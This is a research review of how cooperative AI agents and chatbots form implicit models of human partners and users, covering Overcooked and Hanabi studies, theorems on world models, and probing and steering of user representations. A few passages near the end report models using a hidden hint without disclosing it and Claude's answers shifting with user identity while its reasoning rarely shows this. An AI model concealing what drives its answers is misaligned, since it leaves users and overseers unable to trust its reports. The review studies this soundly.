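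In tests with programs, training without the prediction task clearly lowered scores. Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people, assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and had them play one game with each of six agents. The new agent scored significantly higher than all five others, although four of those had trained in the test kitchens and it had not. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. The comparison did not include E3T, which scored best in the study by Jha and colleagues, or any agent trained on human data. People also did not play with a version that lacked the prediction task, so the evidence that prediction helps comes only from the tests with programs.

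A linear probe on the agent's internal representation z classified the partner as an early, middle or late copy more accurately than chance, and its accuracy improved as a game went on. The same kind of probe failed on the agent that had trained across kitchens with only copies of itself. When people played, the probe's classifications loosely matched their reported experience, and those classed as late copies reported the most experience on average. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, even though it had never trained with a person.

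The agent's behaviour also changed with its partner's skill. In one position in Coordination Ring, the agent is carrying an onion, the upper pot holds two onions, and the right-hand pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot, which is nearby and which the partner will probably fill. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete at least one soup. Across all five standard kitchens, the agent's choices in the same position depended on its partner's skill more than chance would explain.

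This comes close to passing the three tests for an implicit human model. Information about skill can be read from z, and some of it carries over to people. The evidence that the agent uses this information is less complete, because the researchers did not change z to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too. They also say z captures broad skill more than what a particular partner is about to do.

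### Policies written by language models

Chirra and colleagues' main method used no neural-network training. They gave a language model the rules of a game and two hours to write a policy as program code, and told it the policy would have to work with independently written partners. The model could test its code by having the policy play with itself or with partners the model made up, but not with the independently written ones. Once finished, the policy ran without the language model.

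In OvercookedV2, the harder version of the game, policies that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote separately averaged about 176 points across six kitchens when paired with one another. The best earlier results for each kitchen average about 56. The models also wrote policies for Yokai, a cooperative game in which players move face-down cards to group them by colour. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 6.9 and those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6.5. Earlier methods scored 0.3 at most, and pairs of people averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games.

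The code shows how these policies deal with a partner. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, only one cook can see the recipe and has to tell the other by placing markers on counters. A policy by GPT-6 Astra keeps a list of ways the other cook might read the markers, each with a probability. When the other cook starts a soup, the policy multiplies the probability of each reading by 0.98 if it predicted the ingredient the cook used, and by 0.02 if it predicted the other one. It then picks the markers most likely to get the right soup from this partner. If the other cook is also run by a policy by GPT-6 Astra, it can treat a change of markers partway through a soup as a correction.

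Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a Hanabi policy that predicts which card its partner will probably discard after each possible hint, and favours hints that save an important card. The policy relies less on its interpretation of the partner's hints after one of them leads to a failed play, and stops using that interpretation after two. The same model also wrote several simulated partners to test its OvercookedV2 policy on, including some that moved at half speed. These are explicit models of a partner that anyone who reads code can inspect.

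The instruction to expect strangers mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote policies that scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between that score and their score with strangers.

The policies were made without recorded games, but the language models had learned from an enormous amount of human text. The models may already have known the tests, so the researchers quizzed them. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, yet its policies beat every earlier method in them. Policies also worked well together in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. Memory of the benchmark therefore can't explain much of the result. The quiz could not rule out general knowledge of how people signal, take turns and make mistakes, which might account for a good deal of it.

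### Human-like bots as test partners

No people played with the written policies. In Hanabi, the researchers used two kinds of bot as substitutes for people, and the results show that the choice of substitute can matter a lot.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) built bots to stand in for human partners, because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. The bots were first trained by behaviour cloning on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site. Cloning alone copes badly with positions missing from these games, and an unfamiliar partner will soon create some. The clones were therefore trained further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy. With too weak a penalty, the bot will play well but no longer resemble a person, and with too strong a penalty it will keep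 the clone's weaknesses.

Researchers could also tune their agents to the quirks of a public bot, so Dizdarević and colleagues keep the bots on their own server, require researchers to register each test in advance, and have released only 3,079 of the recorded games. The recorded players all used the H-group conventions, which tell players how to interpret hints. The bots therefore represent a community of enthusiasts better than they represent beginners.

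A member of the Hanabi community wrote the second kind of bot to follow the H-group conventions. The table gives average scores out of 25 in two-player games. Off-Belief Learning limits how much agents infer from each other's past moves.

| Method | With separate runs of the same method | With the human-like bots | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a bonus for varied actions | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
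| Off-Belief Learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Policy written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied as text | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play network guided by that written policy | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Agents that agree almost perfectly with others of their own kind can be poor partners for anything else. More worryingly, Off-Belief Learning looks like a good partner for people when tested with one kind of bot and a hopeless one when tested with the other, although both kinds derive from the same conventions. Tests in Overcooked raise similar doubts. Yu and colleagues found that the standard cloned humans showed only a narrow range of real players' behaviour, which may be why their agent had only a small advantage when paired with the clones.

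### Which claim survives

Agents can learn to cooperate with people without recordings of human play, at least in Overcooked. Fictitious Co-Play outscored an agent trained on recordings when each was paired with real people, and later methods have outscored Fictitious Co-Play.

These results leave open whether a machine can do without any information from people. In all these experiments, the designers knew in advance how the task would be scored. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if the score doesn't match how people approach the task, as happened with the tomatoes. The repair relied on the designers' guesses about what a cook might care about. Arbitrary conventions are even harder to guess. In two-player Hanabi, neural networks trained without human data scored no more than 5.6 with the convention bot, and the written policies did far better once they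 had a text that explained the conventions. That text came from people, though it wasn't a recording of anyone's play.

The claim that successful agents acquire some model of varied partners is better supported. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from a game in which four agents must each reach a different goal, with 24 ways to divide the four goals among them. E3T, which trains a network to predict the partner, scored 990 with copies of itself but only 131 with separately trained agents. Kang and colleagues kept E3T's prediction and random actions but added training partners that had learned to avoid particular states and so reached their goals in different ways. The score with separately trained agents rose to 957. Learning to predict partners seems to help little if the partners in training are all much alike.

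The agent that Jha and colleagues trained across kitchens with only copies of itself is harder to explain. People liked working with it, yet when Zhang and colleagues probed the same kind of agent, they found no sign that it encoded its partner's skill. It may hold other information about partners that nobody has looked for. It may also manage with good general rules, such as going round whoever is in the way, since both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Zhang and colleagues also tested such agents in a simpler game, where two players had to meet at one of two goals. With strangers in new layouts, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had trained with varied partners. The best partners in these studies do seem to learn how partners differ, but this pattern comes from only a handful of methods and doesn't show whether a sufficiently capable agent could cooperate well without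 doing so.

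## What theorems say about competence and models

A theorem could show that every good partner must contain a model of human behaviour, because a theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, including agents nobody has built yet.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some outcome steady while the system around it changes, as a thermostat does with room temperature. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, every good regulator must "be (contain)" a model of the system it regulates. A machine that works well with people regulates an outcome that depends on them. If the law held in the everyday sense of "model", every such machine would contain a human model.

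Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved something much narrower. In their set-up, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more varied. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state of the system with the same action.

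Their proof has two steps. First, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability toward whichever action makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven would lower the entropy, so this regulator was not among the best. Second, if both actions lead to the same outcome, dropping one makes the regulator simpler and no worse.

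The "model" in the theorem is therefore only a function from states to actions, and the function can be constant. An automatic door that is stuck open has the same outcome whatever people do, because it lets everyone through. It responds to every state by staying open, so by this definition it is a model of the people who walk through it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, where they do not accept a fixed response to each state as meaningful evidence of a model. Entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a car that crashes at every junction always has the same outcome. Conant and Ashby describe another measure, whether the outcome falls within a set of good ones, but their proof doesn't use it.

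### How either-or goals reveal predictions

Richens and colleagues wanted a theorem about world models in a stronger sense, as predictors of how the environment will change after each possible action. Their environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P that depends only on s and a. The agent can see the state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

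The simplest goals are to take some action now, to be in some state at the next step, or to reach some state eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also include alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that can either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

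The proof extracts predictions from the agent's choices between alternatives. Say the researcher wants to know how likely the driver opposite is to give way when a driverless car creeps forward at a four-way stop:

1. The researcher gives the car the goal of getting into this situation ten times and creeping forward each time.
2. The car can succeed in two ways, and its first action commits it to one of them. If it starts by flashing its lights, the driver must give way more than k times out of ten. If it starts by honking, the driver must give way at most k times.
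3. The researcher raises k from 0 to 10 and notes where the car switches from flashing to honking.

If the driver gives way with probability 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, and the chance of more than seven is about 38%. The best policy is therefore to flash for every k up to 6 and honk from 7 onwards. Dividing this switching point by the 10 trials recovers the driver's probability of 0.7. A car with a failure rate of 0.3 would have to switch at the same point, because the worse action always has less than 70% of the better action's chance of meeting the goal. The researcher needs only the car's first action for each goal, and can find the probability without looking inside the car's network or waiting for it to finish the trials.

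### The error bound

Each trial contains two sub-goals (get into the situation and act, then see the result), and the first action adds one more, so ten trials make a goal of depth 21. Theorem 1 gives the accuracy of the estimate, P̂, for any depth above 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a reaction with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.053 at a depth of 201. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the bound. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy would still have to encode the probability to within 0.05 if it maintained that performance at a depth of 2,001.

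The bound is much less helpful for rare reactions, though one of these might be the most important for a car to predict. Suppose a driver responds to the creeping car by accelerating, with probability 0.01. At a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.021, which is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. This is because of the goals the bound is based on. A depth of 51 allows 25 trials, and the chance that the driver never accelerates in 25 trials is about 78%. An agent that knows the true probability should therefore bet on "never", as would an agent that treats the reaction as impossible. Even a perfect agent would have no reason to bet otherwise until there were 69 trials, at a depth of 139. Other goals could distinguish the two agents sooner, for example by setting the rare reaction against something rarer still, but the bound isn't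 based on them.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the maximum depth set to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. But these agents already planned with an explicit world model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, but leaves open whether an agent without an explicit model would have learned one.

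### From world models to human models

The environment in the theorem can contain people. The state can include what another driver has just done, and the next state can include how that driver responds to the machine. P is then the probability of a human reaction to something the machine does, and a sufficiently competent agent's policy must approximately encode it. A researcher can extract this information about people from the policy, so it comes close to being an implicit human model.

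The theorem also removes part of the difficulty with machines that only act as if they had beliefs. A machine hard-wired to take a risk on its partner makes one bet, which a wide range of beliefs could justify. An agent that can handle all the either-or goals makes a bet at every threshold, and only a narrow range of probabilities is consistent with all those bets. Richens and colleagues contrast this with theorems that assign beliefs to an agent because its choices are orderly. Those theorems can fit a world model even to a random policy, whereas Theorem 1 recovers the environment's real probabilities. The proof holds whether training or an engineer put the right bets into the policy.

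But the recovered model contains only probabilities of what happens next. One driver may give way out of politeness and another because they are looking at their phone. If both give way equally often in the same states, they have the same transition probabilities, and the theorem does not require the policy to distinguish them. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that a competent partner must model people's beliefs or goals, since a black-box predictor of behaviour would satisfy it.

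The probabilities also leave out some facts about cause and effect. Richens and colleagues show that when two things change in the same time step, the probabilities don't determine which caused the other, such as whether a driver looked up because they were slowing down or the other way round. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that even exact probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Suppose half of all drivers give way if the car creeps forward, and half give way if it waits. These may be the same drivers, in which case creeping has no effect. Or creeping may make one half give way and stop the other half from doing so. The machine's policy could be perfect for every goal in the theorem and still not determine which is true.

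Richens and colleagues add that the theorem proves the policy encodes a world model but does not establish whether the agent uses one to plan.

### How well people fit the assumptions

People fit none of the theorem's main assumptions well. For one thing, their behaviour changes. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen experiment, players learned to keep out of the way of an agent that always took the same route. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and Wołczyk, 2025) points out that when other agents learn, the environment is no longer stationary, and that predicting them accurately means allowing for the beliefs they are forming about the agent predicting them. Its theory describes idealised agents that can do this, including agents that predict one another consistently. The theory concerns what such agents could achieve and does not prove that every competent partner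 must work this way.

One possible repair is to include the driver's memory in the state, so that a driver who follows a fixed rule for learning has fixed transition probabilities again. But this gives up two other assumptions. The machine can't see the driver's memory, so it no longer observes the full state. The proof also needs the same state to recur 25 times for a goal of depth 51, and the state now changes with each encounter because the driver remembers the earlier ones. Reachability fails more drastically too, since a machine can't undo an injury and may never win back someone's trust.

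Later work has relaxed the assumption of full observability more than any other. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) first extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This weakens the guarantee. In the example with P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the bound rises from about 0.105 to 0.19. Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds if the agent can't see the state directly.

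This second result covers a partner's hidden moods and intentions only if the agent's goals refer to those hidden states. For example, a driverless car might have the goal that its passenger feels safe, whatever the passenger says, and it could achieve this without ever finding out. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, the best agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, these probabilities make no difference to the best policy, so nobody could recover them from it. Designers can usually check only observable goals, such as whether the passenger presses a button marked "comfortable", and the result gives no guarantee for these goals.

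Of the theorem's requirements, competence at many goals probably matters most for existing machines. The proof needs only a few goals for each probability it recovers, but these goals are unusual. One example is making other drivers give way at most twelve times in 25, which no company trains a car to do. The Overcooked agents have a single goal, to score well in the kitchen, so the theorem implies nothing about what they contain.

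*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that requiring one failure rate across all goals is unrealistic. It considers agents that choose an action from the current state and the goal alone. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which the agent does worse than that rate allows. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes a maximum depth, but it means that nobody can extract an ever more accurate model from one of these imperfect agents by making the goals deeper while keeping the failure rate fixed.

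Lu and colleagues also observe that an agent can often succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the world that don't matter to its tasks. A delivery robot might predict very well whether pedestrians will step aside, and have no idea how they would react if it followed them into a lift. Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time, using only goals that test it. The resulting error bound is

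1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The first part shrinks faster with depth than the bound in Theorem 1, but the second part doesn't shrink at all. With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, about 0.03 remains however deep the goals are. The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so anyone using it for a human partner would first have to find out how people react.

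### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, whose goals depend only on the state that immediately follows their action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy cannot be used to bound any single transition probability. To choose well, the agent needs only to identify the action most likely to produce the result it wants. It can correctly choose waving over honking without estimating whether waving works 90% or 2% of the time.

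This result is relevant to proposals to build short-sighted agents on purpose. The theorem rules out recovering the probabilities from the policy, but it doesn't show that such agents would know nothing about people. The agent uses the fact that waving to drivers works at least as well as honking, and on a broad definition of "human model" that fact counts as a crude one.

### When a machine must remember who it is working with

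A more promising line of work for cooperation concerns what an agent must remember when it can't see everything that matters. Nayebi's version requires the agent to do well only on average over a chosen set of tests, and lets it act partly at random. In each test, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If it does well on average, it must usually bet correctly when the odds clearly favour one side.

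Suppose two drivers look identical at a junction, but one has always given way before and the other never has. The first will give way with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. A machine whose memory treats the two histories alike has to make the same bet about whether each driver will give way, so it wins half its bets on average when it could have won 90%. Nayebi generalises this to a lower limit on how badly an agent must do if its memory merges histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

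The conclusion applies only to distinctions that matter for the tests. If no test depends on the difference between two drivers, the agent does not need to remember it. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting on simple bets may show only whether a probability is above or below one half, and that recovering the number requires bets at many different odds.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result without special betting tasks. In its setting, the agent faces one of several possible environments and is not told which. If two environments lead to the same visible state but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive with a different memory in each. An environment can include a partner, so the hidden difference could be the kind of partner the agent has. Unlike Theorem 1, this result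 applies to an agent with only one goal.

The earlier game is an example. The risky move earns 8 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if not, while the safe move always earns 3. Suppose the machine watches its partner before choosing, but its memory ends up the same whether or not the partner is a cooperator. It must then take the risk with the same probability, q, in both cases. Compared with the best choice, it loses an average of 5(1 − q) points with cooperators and 2q with the others. For any q, at least one of these losses is 10/7 points (about 1.4) or more. A machine that loses less than that with both kinds of partner must have remembered something that distinguishes them.

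The agent's memory can be as small as a single bit that records whether the partner seems cooperative. Yamin and colleagues stress that their result doesn't imply a full model of how the environment behaves. To recover such a model from the memory, they must also assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of extra goals that test one-step predictions.

Their result also establishes nothing if one action is nearly the best with every kind of partner. In some kitchens, going around whoever is in the way may be such an action.

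## Implicit models of people found inside trained systems

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents playing Overcooked remember more about their partners when they can use that information. They trained some agents that could exploit differences between partners and some that could not, then looked for information about the partner in each agent's memory.

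### An agent that assigns the work

The main agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory (here a list of 128 numbers) from one time step to the next and updates it with each new observation. It learned by reinforcement learning, earning reward when the team delivered soup and, early in training, small bonuses for useful steps such as putting an onion in the pot. It earned no reward for predictions about its partner, and the designers gave it no component for making them.

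The partners were programs that could prepare ingredients and serve soup, each with its own speed at each job. One might wait one time step between actions when preparing ingredients and nine when serving. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it could decide which job its partner did at any moment. To assign jobs well, it had to find out what the partner was good at.

Of the three comparison agents, one had no memory, and another had a memory but trained with only one partner. The third trained with the full range of partners but could not influence which jobs they did. Instead, its partner changed jobs halfway through, so that the agent could still see it do both jobs.

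In tests with new partners, the main agent delivered more soups than the memoryless agent and the single-partner agent. It also had partners spend more of their time on whichever job they did faster.

The researchers then recorded the memories of the three recurrent agents in games with 46 partners, and trained linear probes to recover each partner's speed from them. At the start of a game, before the agent had seen its partner do anything, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three agents, most for the main agent, less for the agent that had trained with only one partner, and least for the agent without influence.

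This last comparison is the study's most informative result. The agent without influence had met just as many kinds of partner as the main agent, so variety alone did not produce a detailed model. The main agent could also act on what it learned about its partner. A result in the appendix supports this interpretation. When the researchers let the main agent act too quickly, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner, presumably because it could do most of the cooking itself.

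The accuracy of the probes is weaker evidence than the differences between agents. Accuracy also rose for the single-partner agent, which had no reason to track speed. A recurrent memory keeps traces of recent events, and a fast partner causes different events from a slow one, so a probe can probably recover some information about speed from almost any such network. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not measure this effect by running the same probes on the raw observations. They also did not steer the memory, so the evidence that the agent used the information comes from how it assigned jobs.

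### A change of partner, and agents that cannot see

In another experiment, the partner could change mid-game without warning. The test games began with a partner fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. Halfway through, a partner with the opposite strengths replaced it. Soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens tested. The agent had kept its first partner mostly on ingredients and moved the new one mostly to serving. Its memory also shifted from a pattern typical of games with the first kind of partner to one typical of the second. An agent that had learned only a good average policy would not have behaved like this.

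The researchers also trained agents that could not see their partner and received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were carrying. The partner prepared onions with some random error, and the agent had to work out from the results how much it could leave to the partner. Agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for single-partner agents and 1.08 for memoryless ones. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges even here, but they support this with scores rather than probes. The scores show that memory and varied training helped, but an agent that can't see the kitchen also needs memory to keep track of its own work.

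All the partners in these experiments were programs that obeyed instantly and differed in one or two numbers. People tire, learn, misunderstand and sometimes refuse, so an agent's memory of two speeds would be a poor model of a human cook. The condition for forming a model seems more likely to carry over to people. A system that assigns shifts, or a tutor that chooses the next exercise, gains from telling people apart, so training may give it an implicit human model that nobody asked for. But influence over the partner is probably not necessary for a model to form, since the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent, whose training rewarded prediction, encoded its partner's skill without being able to give orders.

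### What the sender of a message wants

Language models are also trained to predict text, so information about a text's author can improve their predictions during training even if they have no influence over anyone. It is less obvious that a model will use this information when it replies to a user.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied what happens when people show a chatbot something they have made. Some want the achievement recognised, and others want criticism. Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. The messages in each pair had identical endings, for example presenting a birdhouse and saying that it now worked. One message began with the sender saying how proud they were, and the other began with a request for blunt criticism.

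Kwon recorded a model's internal activity at the end of each message, just before the reply would begin. Kwon trained the linear probe on seven phrasings of each intent and tested it on the eighth, holding out each phrasing in turn. In Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, the probe scored 1.00, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, about chance. The probe scored 0.74 at the sixth layer and 1.00 at the twenty-fourth, as one would expect if the network computes the intent gradually instead of copying it from the wording. The best layer also gave perfect or near-perfect scores in five other models.

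The senders in these messages stated what they wanted. In a harder version, they only implied it, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. Probes still identified the intent 87% to 95% of the time. Word counts identified it 65% of the time, so some of the evidence was in the vocabulary.

Despite this, Qwen2.5-3B gave senders the recognition they wanted only about 65% of the time. Its other replies offered unrequested feedback. Steering raised the figure to 98%. Kwon and two other people also rated a sample of replies without knowing which came from the steered model. By majority vote, the figures were 71% without steering and 100% with it.

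Steering shows that activity along this direction can change the reply, but not that the model normally relies on it. Kwon's explanation is that the unsteered model often fails to act on the intent it represents. Steering had almost no effect at the layer where the probe first scored 1.00 and started to work only four layers later, though Kwon acknowledges that the same delay might appear for information that models do act on. The intervention was also crude, since in the two smaller Qwen models it cut the share of replies that gave criticism to people who had asked for it from nearly 80% to about 10%.

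Only three of the six models clearly had this problem. The others already gave people the recognition they wanted between 82% and 93% of the time. A further test compared people who wanted sympathy with people who wanted solutions. Probes could tell the two groups apart moderately well, but steering along the learned direction worked no better than steering along random ones. Kwon, the sole author, also used mostly template messages and small open-weight models (models whose internal values anyone can download). Larger and newer systems may have a smaller gap or none.

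### Guesses about the user

A chatbot's reply can also depend on who the user seems to be, and the user may never learn that it did. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalisation as inferring a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailoring the response to it.

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed a chatbot's guesses about its user. Linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as the conversation went on. Users could change a guess they disagreed with, and the system steered the model's internal activity to match. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up study by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports consistent evidence, across several open-weight chatbots, of directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to guesses about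 the user.

The dashboard's probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that this accuracy reveals little about the chatbot. The probes had trained on conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes, and the users' messages were full of clues to those attributes. Garg trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without access to the chatbot's internal activity, and it was 92% to 98% accurate.

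Garg proposes reporting how much of the available room for improvement a probe achieves:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. For gender, the probe scored 0.94 and the floor was 0.92. With a ceiling of 1, the probe achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor. For education, the probe scored slightly below the floor. Garg warns that U is unstable when the floor is this high, and concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. This criticism doesn't apply to the steering behind the dashboard's controls, which is a separate kind of evidence.

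### Reading guesses from ordinary conversations

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to avoid planted clues. They used about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts, and looked for the model's own guess about the user, whether or not it was correct. Their method has four steps:

1. After the model has read a conversation, the researchers ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user and record the probability it gives each answer.
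2. They take the model's internal activity at the end of the conversation, h₁, and compress it into 128 numbers, v = Ah₁.
3. A second copy of the model sees the question but not the conversation. The researchers add Bv to its internal activity, h₂, so that it becomes h₂ + Bv.
4. They adjust A and B, and leave the model itself alone, until the second copy's answers match the first's as closely as possible.

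The second copy gets information from the conversation only through v. Training therefore selects information that can be both read out and used.

The researchers then changed v to see whether the guesses would change. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute. Steering the uncompressed activity flipped 21%, and a random change of the same size flipped 13%. Outside multiple-choice questions, changing v could give a story a different protagonist or produce a different film recommendation, and changing the model's guess about a user's intentions altered how often it refused requests.

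Holmov and colleagues also trained probes in the older way, on text with planted statements about the user. With Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar text but only 0.43 on ordinary conversations. A dashboard could therefore work very well in a laboratory demonstration but poorly for its intended users.

The method treats the answer to a multiple-choice question as the model's belief, but a model asked for a user's income has to pick an option even if no guess about income affected its earlier replies. Holmov and colleagues accept that the guesses may depend on how they ask. Other tools rely less on a fixed list of questions. In 2025, Dami Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained a second language model to describe the user from a chatbot's internal activity. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports a related tool that finds user attributes and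 detects when a model has used a hidden hint but doesn't say so when asked.

### Whether the guesses change the answers

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had five open-weight models recommend films after matched pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair contained cues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or of playground games, but never named the group. The other kept the same topics and replaced the cues with neutral remarks. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users did not shift the recommendations of any.

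For each pair, the researchers also measured how far the cues had moved the model's internal activity. Larger movements generally went with larger changes in the recommendations, most clearly for the cues with strong effects, and the highest correlation was 0.87. Removing the direction associated with a cue while the model wrote its answer could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. This is evidence that the models used the information, but it's less clear that the information was about the user. If someone talks about playground games, a model may recommend children's films because the two subjects are related, without guessing the person's age.

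Outside researchers can't inspect the internal activity of the most capable commercial systems, so evidence about these systems comes from their answers. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude the names and email addresses of 280 real or invented users, along with tasks unrelated to the users' identities. In one task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then rated its confidence that it would act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users, and 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training. Askell's name also lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families.

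The experiment shows that information about the user can affect answers to unrelated questions, though most of these effects are small. It does not test whether models can work out who someone is, since the researchers supplied the identities. The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the effect. In Claude's main test, the reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of it.

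### Representing a state of mind and acting on it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others. Suppose a colleague hasn't heard that a meeting has moved to another room. A language model might correctly answer that she doesn't know about the move but, when asked which room she will go to, name the new one. Kwon cites the test set *SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence of this kind of gap between inferring a mental state when asked about it and applying the inference unprompted.

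Kwon found a similar gap inside a model and showed that prompting does not always help. Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish for recognition 93% of the time when the instructions stated the sender's intent outright, but telling it only to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65% to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model took the vague instruction as permission to help. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model represents what someone wants and whether it acts on that.

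The tests also need to cover the person the model is talking to. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) points out that earlier work on the internal mechanisms of theory of mind focused on characters in stories. A model that tracks a character's beliefs may not track those of its user. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, propose having a model write the user's next message, to see whether that message reacts to what has just happened in the conversation.

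At a workshop in January 2026, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests of theory of mind (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*). Bird argued that the core of theory of mind is generalising a person's traits from one context to another. By that standard, a chatbot that correctly guesses a user's mood from one message has shown very little theory of mind. A better test would check whether it can use what it learned about someone while helping them plan a holiday to predict how they will take criticism of their essay.

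### Whether a readout makes an implicit model safe to rely on

A perfect dashboard would show everything about the user that affects the reply and nothing else. Existing methods can miss information that affects the reply or show information that doesn't. Kwon's probe identified the sender's intent even when the reply didn't reflect it, so a dashboard built on that probe would have shown users that the chatbot had understood their intent just before it gave them unwanted advice.

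A probe can also miss information when its labels don't match how the network represents that information. Garg gives an example from a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, in which a move can flip discs to the other colour. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored 0.74. Predictions based only on who had originally placed each disc, ignoring flips, scored 0.80, so the network seemed to represent nothing more than that. But when researchers labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, a linear probe scored 0.99, because the network had represented the board in those terms all along.

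Something similar may be true of models of people. Holmov and colleagues studied four attributes of users, namely whether they had good intentions, trusted AI, tolerated its errors and behaved in a friendly way. In all three models they studied, the steering directions for these attributes were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (identical directions score 1). A dashboard that showed each attribute separately would therefore present one broad judgement as four.

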